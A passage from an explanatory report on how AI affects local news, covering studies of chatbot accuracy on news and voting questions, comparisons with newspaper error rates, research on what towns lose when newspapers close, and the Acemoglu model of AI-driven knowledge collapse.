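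Real users don't choose from five options. When the researchers removed the options, the best systems' scores fell by 11% to 13%, leaving roughly one answer in five wrong. That is similar to the EBU's 20%, but these questions were much harder because they asked for details such as the time and place of a car crash.

More than 70% of the errors happened because the model found the wrong page or no relevant page. When it found the right one, it almost always gave the right answer. Accuracy in Hindi was only 79%, against 89% to 91% in the other languages, and the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The BBC is unusually easy to find online, so the models would probably have done worse on a small newspaper's stories.

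The models did much worse on questions that contained a mistake. For example, a user might ask which court convicted the director of the housing authority, when the director had resigned without being charged. A good answer would correct the mistake. Accuracy on such questions fell to between 19% and 70%, and one model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time, the highest rate among the models.

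Accuracy has not improved steadily on every measure. The Next Web reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of NewsGuard's tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to figures the EBU cites. A year later, NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots about 30 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. The tests used different questions, but the later results don't suggest that the problem kept growing.

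### Voting rules before the midterms

Questions about how to vote are a hard test for AI because the rules vary by place and change between elections. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews. The researchers took the wording of their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

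Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Gardner reports that a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes Claude giving registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit replied that the ordinary website gave comparable results (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR, 2026).

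States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. In autumn 2025 its researchers found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's AI answers to voters' questions and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. Early in 2026 they found none. But around 2 February, Google began replacing its summaries of election topics with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT's improvement is more meaningful, although ChatGPT left out candidates in nearly nine out of ten answers about who was running for governor.

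Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, found the highest error rate. Nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections in its study contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Test | When | Questions | Answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | May–June 2025 | General news | 20%, significant errors only |
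| States United | September–October 2025 | Voting and candidates | 7% to 8% |
| States United | January–February 2026 | Voting and candidates | None found |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Details of that day's news, multiple choice | 4% to 31%, depending on the model |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg | Published May 2026 | Elections | Nearly 36% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | How to vote | 13.9%, including outdated answers |

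These tests differ too much for the table to show a trend. Chatbots now seem fairly reliable on simple, stable facts, but not on local or recently changed ones. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports a similar pattern. The charity asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old policies as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

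### How often newspapers are wrong

Newspapers make many mistakes too. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, sent stories from American newspapers to people named in them and asked them to mark any errors. In his 2005 study of 14 newspapers, respondents found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories, though some of these were matters of judgement. A second study, of ten newspapers, counted only factual errors and found them in 1,220 stories, about half of those checked.

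The EBU's 20% figure counts only chatbot answers with significant inaccuracies. Adding answers with minor ones, using its published counts, brings the share to 48%. By that crude measure, chatbots in 2025 were wrong about as often as American newspapers were twenty years earlier.

The comparison is rough. A newspaper story is usually longer than a chatbot's answer, so it has more to get wrong. The people named in a story know their own part of it well but may miss errors elsewhere. Most importantly, the newspapers were publishing previously unpublished facts, while the chatbots were answering questions that many newsrooms had already covered. AI does worse when articles are compared with articles. In one such comparison, 41 in 100 machine-written newspaper articles contained a false or invented claim, against 5 in 100 human-written ones.

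The EBU acknowledges that all news organisations make such errors but argues that they have robust ways of correcting them. Maier's second study casts doubt on this, because the papers had corrected only 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories. Still, a newspaper's mistake stays in print, where the person it concerns can find it and complain, whereas someone whom a chatbot misquotes in a private conversation will probably never know.

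### Thousands of sites and few readers

NewsGuard had found 49 AI content farms by May 2023 and more than 2,000 by October 2025. These totals depend partly on how hard people search for them, and new sites cost almost nothing to start.

Readers seem to see much less of this material than its volume suggests. Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new articles on the web, but that people had written 86% of the articles in Google's results. The estimate covers all kinds of articles, so the share in news could differ. If content farms took 2% of newspapers' advertising, the invented newspaper would lose 0.16 million of its 8 million in advertising revenue, far less than the 0.96 million in the earlier example of losses to AI. There are still no reliable figures for the share content farms actually take.

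In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. Falsehoods were already plentiful and cheap to produce, so a larger supply would change little unless more people wanted them. Most people see little misinformation, and a small minority who seek it out account for most of its consumption. More convincing fakes would add little, since crude ones already satisfy people who want to believe them. Messages tailored to each reader would still have to get that reader's attention.

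The 2024 elections largely supported them. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI-made disinformation across the British, French and European elections. Low interest in politics also limits the reach of true stories. A study that Capozza and colleagues review found that during the 2024 American campaign, the median participant's phone displayed election-related terms for 21 seconds a day.

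The argument is weaker for AI answers, because a person who asks an honest question isn't looking for falsehoods. The chatbot selects the sources, so a page that nobody reads can still reach people through its answers. In the Forum AI study, chatbots cited state-controlled outlets in 35% of answers on foreign policy, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that hostile groups can influence chatbots by targeting subjects with little reliable information. Mass-produced articles therefore matter most where few reporters work.

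### A warning to the readers of one newspaper

Even if few people read AI fakes, worrying about them could change where people go for news. Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante, Felix Hagemeister and Ananya Sen tested this in 2025 with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, one of Germany's leading dailies. They surveyed the newspaper's readers and showed some of them, chosen at random, how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated images. They then compared the two groups' visits to the newspaper's site and how many subscribers in each group stayed.

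The demonstration raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news by 0.1, including trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. The drop in trust is small, enough to move an average reader from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. Yet daily visits rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards, and after five months subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, or about a third fewer cancellations. These figures imply that about 33 in every 1,000 subscribers left in the comparison group and about 22 in the group that had the demonstration.

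Campante and his colleagues explain that a trustworthy source becomes relatively more valuable as misinformation spreads, even if people trust everything a little less. Suppose a reader's trust is 80 out of 100 for this newspaper and 60 for everything else online. If the demonstration lowers these to 77 and 45, the newspaper's lead grows from 20 points to 32. An unfamiliar local site would fall from 60 to 45 like the rest, so it would gain no advantage.

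The experiment cannot show what would happen at other newspapers, because its participants already read the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and knew its reputation. A long-established local paper may have a similar reputation in its own town, but a new or little-known outlet does not, and fake local sites are easy to mistake for real ones. Small papers also gain less money from the same effect. If retention improved by 1.1% at the local paper with 5,000 subscribers paying 100 a year, it would keep 55 more of them, worth 5,500, or about a ninth of a reporter who costs 50,000. The national paper with 500,000 subscribers contributing 20 each would keep 5,500 more, worth 110,000, enough for two reporters.

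AI could also damage newspapers by misquoting them. The EBU found that 15% of answers that used a participating broadcaster's reporting misrepresented it with significant inaccuracies. It also cites a BBC survey in which 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained mistakes. Survey answers are weaker evidence than what subscribers did in Germany, but this survey covers people with no particular loyalty to a newspaper.

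Readers who doubt AI news don't have to turn to newspapers, either. Capozza and colleagues report that 54% of people in 48 markets got news from social media or video networks in the previous week, slightly more than from news organisations' own sites. A growing share follow individual podcasters, YouTubers and newsletter writers, some of whom do no reporting. In Britain, one person in five now uses AI to access news, but the BBC still dominates (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). If British readers turn to news sources they trust, the BBC might benefit far more than a local paper.

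### What a label does to trust

A newspaper that uses AI could try to protect its reputation by telling readers so. Mattis and de Vreese (2025) review the research in *Breaking the News?* and find that readers generally want this disclosure but that it can backfire.

Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed Americans news articles with and without a label saying AI had generated them. The label made people trust the news organisation less, though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or fair. The drop in trust was concentrated among people who trusted news more to begin with. Listing an article's sources removed most of the drop.

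Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a larger experiment on headlines, with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people less likely to believe a headline or want to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. The main reason for it was that people assumed AI had done all the work without supervision.

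These results give publishers a reason not to disclose their use of AI, since a newspaper that does so loses trust that a secretive competitor keeps. They also suggest that vague labels are the worst kind, because readers can't tell from "AI-generated" whether a reporter did any of the work. Naming the reporter and listing the sources would make this clear, but a newspaper can do that only if it sent a reporter to cover the story.

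## What the public knows when reporting shrinks

Bell, California, a Los Angeles suburb of about 37,000 people with a median household income of about $30,000, lost its local newspaper in the late 1990s. Its town manager, Robert Rizzo, started on $72,000 a year in 1993. He was earning $787,637 when *Los Angeles Times* reporters looked into the city's payroll in 2010. Two months later, prosecutors charged eight officials with stealing $5.5 million in public funds. Every taxpayer in Bell gained from the reporting, whether or not they read it. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, use Bell to illustrate what can happen when reporters do not cover a place.

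Reporters can also save public money without publishing anything, because officials who expect someone to notice are less likely to overpay a friend's company. Newspapers cannot charge for this benefit. The housing authority investigation would have cost 20,000 and lost the newspaper 2,000. If it had stopped overpayments of 300,000 a year, the town would have saved fifteen times the cost of the investigation each year.

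Nobody records the contracts that officials decided not to inflate, so economists have estimated the effects of reporting by comparing places before and after a newspaper opened or closed. The main difficulty is that a town's decline may both close its newspaper and worsen its government.

### Newspapers and turnout

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2011), in *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, used directories of American daily newspapers from 1869 to 2004. They compared changes in voter turnout in counties where a paper had opened or closed with changes in other counties of the same state over the same four years. In their main results, which cover the period up to 1928, before most homes had a radio, one more newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points.

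A county's first newspaper had the largest effect on turnout. In a 2009 version of the study, Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that it raised turnout by 1 percentage point and the share of eligible voters who read a paper by 25 percentage points. If the new readers account for the whole increase in turnout, reading a newspaper made a person about 4 percentage points more likely to vote.

Local growth or decline is unlikely to explain the link between newspapers and turnout. Newspapers tended to open in growing towns, where turnout usually falls because newcomers vote less, so growth should make the effect of a new paper look smaller than it is. Turnout rose when a paper opened and had not been rising beforehand. Commercial and legal dailies, which depended on the same economic conditions but carried little politics, had no such effect.

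After television arrived, newspapers' effect on presidential turnout fell to almost zero, while their effect on congressional turnout seems to have lasted, although that estimate is imprecise. Television could replace a newspaper's national coverage but not its local coverage. Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio (2014), in *Meet the Press*, found that new newspapers with local coverage raised turnout in municipal elections and made city governments more efficient in Italian cities between 1993 and 2010, even where a city already had a paper.

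### What lenders charge a town without a newspaper

American towns and counties borrow by selling bonds, and investors want a higher return if they expect waste or cannot tell how officials spend the money. Gao and colleagues studied bonds issued between 1999 and 2015 in 204 counties that lost a newspaper. Starting three years after the loss, the interest rate on new bonds was 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) higher than it would otherwise have been. For revenue bonds, which depend on income from one project such as a toll road, the increase was 10.6 basis points.

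The study's best-known figure, an extra cost of $650,000 per bond issue, is based on ten extra basis points of interest on $65 million over ten years. At 5.5 basis points, the extra cost is about $360,000, or $36,000 a year. If a reporter costs $100,000 a year, a county with three such issues pays roughly that much in extra interest each year.

To separate the effect of losing a newspaper from that of economic decline, Gao and colleagues compared each county that lost one with a neighbour of similar population that had its own newspaper. The gap in borrowing costs between them widened by 7.3 basis points after the loss. Losing a newspaper made no measurable difference in counties with many other newspapers, although a weak economy would have raised borrowing costs there too.

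In their third test, Gao and colleagues use the arrival of Craigslist to predict which counties would lose a newspaper, and they also find higher borrowing costs, by four to six basis points. This is hard to reconcile with Djourelova and colleagues' finding that Craigslist had no measurable effect on the number of newspapers up to 2010. The conflict may be partly because Gao and colleagues count a newspaper as closed if it cuts back to fewer than four issues a week. Of the 296 papers that dropped out of their data, 152 did so for that reason and only 68 closed or were absorbed. Craigslist also reduced political coverage in papers that survived, which could have raised borrowing costs too. The test is therefore better evidence about the effects of losing reporting in general than about the effects of closures.

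After a newspaper closed, counties had about four more government employees per 1,000 residents and collected about $85 more in taxes per person. Gao and colleagues interpret this as inefficiency, though hiring more nurses would produce the same change. The effect on borrowing costs was no smaller in states where more people used the internet, so websites do not seem to have replaced the lost reporting.

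Rebuild Local News, a campaign group, extended these results to the whole country in *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*. To get its total, the group assumes that every place without local news pays 8.6 basis points more to borrow. But Gao and colleagues left out counties that had no daily newspaper at any time during their study period, so their results cannot show that such places pay more.

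### Fines at local workplaces

*When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2021) examines whether companies also behave worse after a local newspaper closes. It covers 26,450 violations of federal rules, on matters such as pollution and workplace safety, at 10,647 factories, shops and other sites owned by listed companies. In the three years after a closure, violations at nearby sites rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, relative to sites elsewhere.

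The increase was concentrated at large or heavily covered companies and in counties with only one newspaper. Large and small companies in the same county face the same local economy, so a general economic decline should have affected both. Heese and colleagues also used Craigslist to predict closures, but this method has the same weakness as in the bond study.

The data include only the violations that regulators caught. If newspapers had helped regulators find offenders, the true increase is larger than the measured one. But the rise in the number of violations is tiny, so the case depends mainly on penalties, which a few very large fines can strongly affect.

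Newspapers monitor some companies less closely than others. Local firms buy advertising and employ many readers, and in one case that both closure studies cite, local media played down pollution by the chemical company DuPont, the area's largest employer.

Both studies probably understate what a town loses when reporting disappears, because newspapers in the comparison counties were shrinking too. Gao and colleagues found that papers about to close published about 80 articles a year on local government and budgets, down from about 150 a few years earlier. AI is more likely to cause gradual cuts like these than sudden closures, and the Craigslist research is the best evidence on gradual cuts.

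### Learning politics from a chatbot

AI may make up for some of this loss by helping people find and understand facts that are already public. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to different sources of information.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,147 people in Britain used either a chatbot or a search engine to research subjects such as immigration and climate change. Both groups came to agree more with true statements and less with false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average and search engine users about 20. In a separate trial with 1,711 people, instructing the chatbot to flatter or persuade its users did not change the result.

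American evidence is similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey tested people on crime rates and vaccine safety. Those who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports a trial in India, Singapore and the United States in which a chatbot slightly improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, while a fixed text and a set of links did not. But in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala warn that chatbots can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

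Chatbots may be more useful for long official documents. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that answered questions from California's 144-page official voter guide. Before the November 2024 election, they gave 1,463 Californians either the chatbot or the guide itself. The chatbot group did 18% better on questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, but no better on basic ones. They were also about half as likely to be very confident of a wrong answer. A week later, the two groups scored the same on a quiz they took without help. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people voted.

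All these trials used topics that governments, scientists or journalists had already published a great deal about. They show that AI can replace a search engine or a voter guide without leaving people less informed, but they do not test what a chatbot can tell people about a town that no reporter covers.

### Where no reporter is left

Unlike BallotBot, the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s tool for monitoring public meetings does not depend on a document that officials have already written for voters. A town without a newspaper could run similar software cheaply, though residents would learn from it only what someone had mentioned at a meeting.

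But the *Chronicle* has reporters who can follow up what the software finds. Someone has to notice that a contract's price is odd, ask for the invoices, call the losing bidder and put the answer in front of people who were not looking for it. A chatbot mostly answers the questions people ask. In Bell, residents already suspected something and, according to a local activist, had tried to get the media's attention. They could have used an AI system to learn that $787,637 was an extraordinary salary for a town manager, but only after someone had obtained the figure.

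Officials might still behave better if they knew that any resident could search what they said, but they might also move awkward discussions out of the recorded meeting. Researchers could test this by adapting the method of the closure studies, since towns will adopt such tools at different times. If borrowing costs fell in towns with the tools relative to towns without them, AI would be doing part of a newspaper's watchdog work.

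### When good advice discourages learning

AI might also reduce what people find out for themselves. Suppose a resident who objects to a building next door reads the planning rules, goes to the hearing and tells her neighbours how the process works. If an AI assistant wrote the objection for her instead, she might get just as good a result with less work, but her neighbours wouldn't learn about the process.

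Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how planning law works, and knowledge of one's own case. People acquire both through the same effort, and the general knowledge they gain becomes available to everyone. AI gives advice only about the individual case. The better that advice is, the less effort people make to learn, and the less they add to shared knowledge.

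In simplified notation, the community's general knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + c) + s

where X is how accurately people understand the subject now, X′ is how accurately they will understand it in the next period, c is what their learning adds, and s is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. With the invented values X = 4, c = 1 and s = 0.05, X′ is also 4, so knowledge holds steady. If AI halves c, knowledge eventually settles at about 2.9. That is not the end of the decline, because people gain less from studying their own case when they understand the subject less well. They therefore learn less, and c falls again.

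Whether general knowledge disappears altogether depends on how strongly people respond when learning becomes less rewarding. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 4%. When general knowledge is already scarce, dividing it by 100 divides the reward for learning by 10 and the learning needed to maintain that knowledge by 10,000. With an elasticity of 2, people's actual learning falls only by a factor of 100, leaving more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, it falls by a factor of a million, and knowledge dwindles to nothing. Sufficiently accurate AI makes this collapse certain if the elasticity is above 4, while below 4 better AI reduces general knowledge without eliminating it.

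As in the Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model, AI's mistakes are protective, here because they give people a reason to keep learning. AI can leave everyone better off when it is moderately accurate and worse off when it is very accurate. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a policy of temporarily halting AI agents and then permanently limiting their accuracy. That policy would be hard to defend to someone who needs good medical advice. The two models also imply different remedies. Licence fees could help newspapers that lose readers to AI answers, but they would not give the resident a reason to attend the hearing.

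Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in this model, and a local newspaper is one such way. In a related model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), replacing specialised local systems for combining information with a single global one makes people worse informed on at least one subject. A town that replaced its newspaper with a general chatbot might be in a similar position.

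### What would test the model

The model's key assumption is that AI replaces the effort that produces shared knowledge without producing any itself. This is already untrue in some sciences, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's role in designing proteins. They show that their main results hold if AI generates some general knowledge, provided it is not a perfect substitute for human learning, though knowledge no longer collapses completely because AI maintains a minimum level. The assumption is more plausible for local government, since much of what matters about a town is not written down until someone asks.

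*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) also objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves expect it to be lower in professions that require years of training, such as medicine. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who could pass on what they know.

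Some evidence supports the first step in the argument. Public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by 25% after ChatGPT appeared. But that does not show that programmers know less. If most of the missing posts repeated old questions, the loss of shared knowledge would be much smaller than 25%.

An experiment with 211 undergraduates found that AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without AI averaged 56.3% on a test, and those who could use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A smaller gain remained after they lost access. However, these students had come to a session to learn, whereas the model concerns people who would stop learning because they no longer needed to. We can therefore infer little from this result about the resident and her planning objection.

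A better test would track what people do when nobody has asked them to study. For local knowledge, researchers could compare places where AI use spread early with similar places where it spread late, and count how many residents attended hearings, requested public records or sent tips to reporters. A large drop in the early places would support the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. If AI made requesting records so easy that many more people did it, residents would be adding to the town's shared knowledge, and the model would be wrong about this kind of knowledge.
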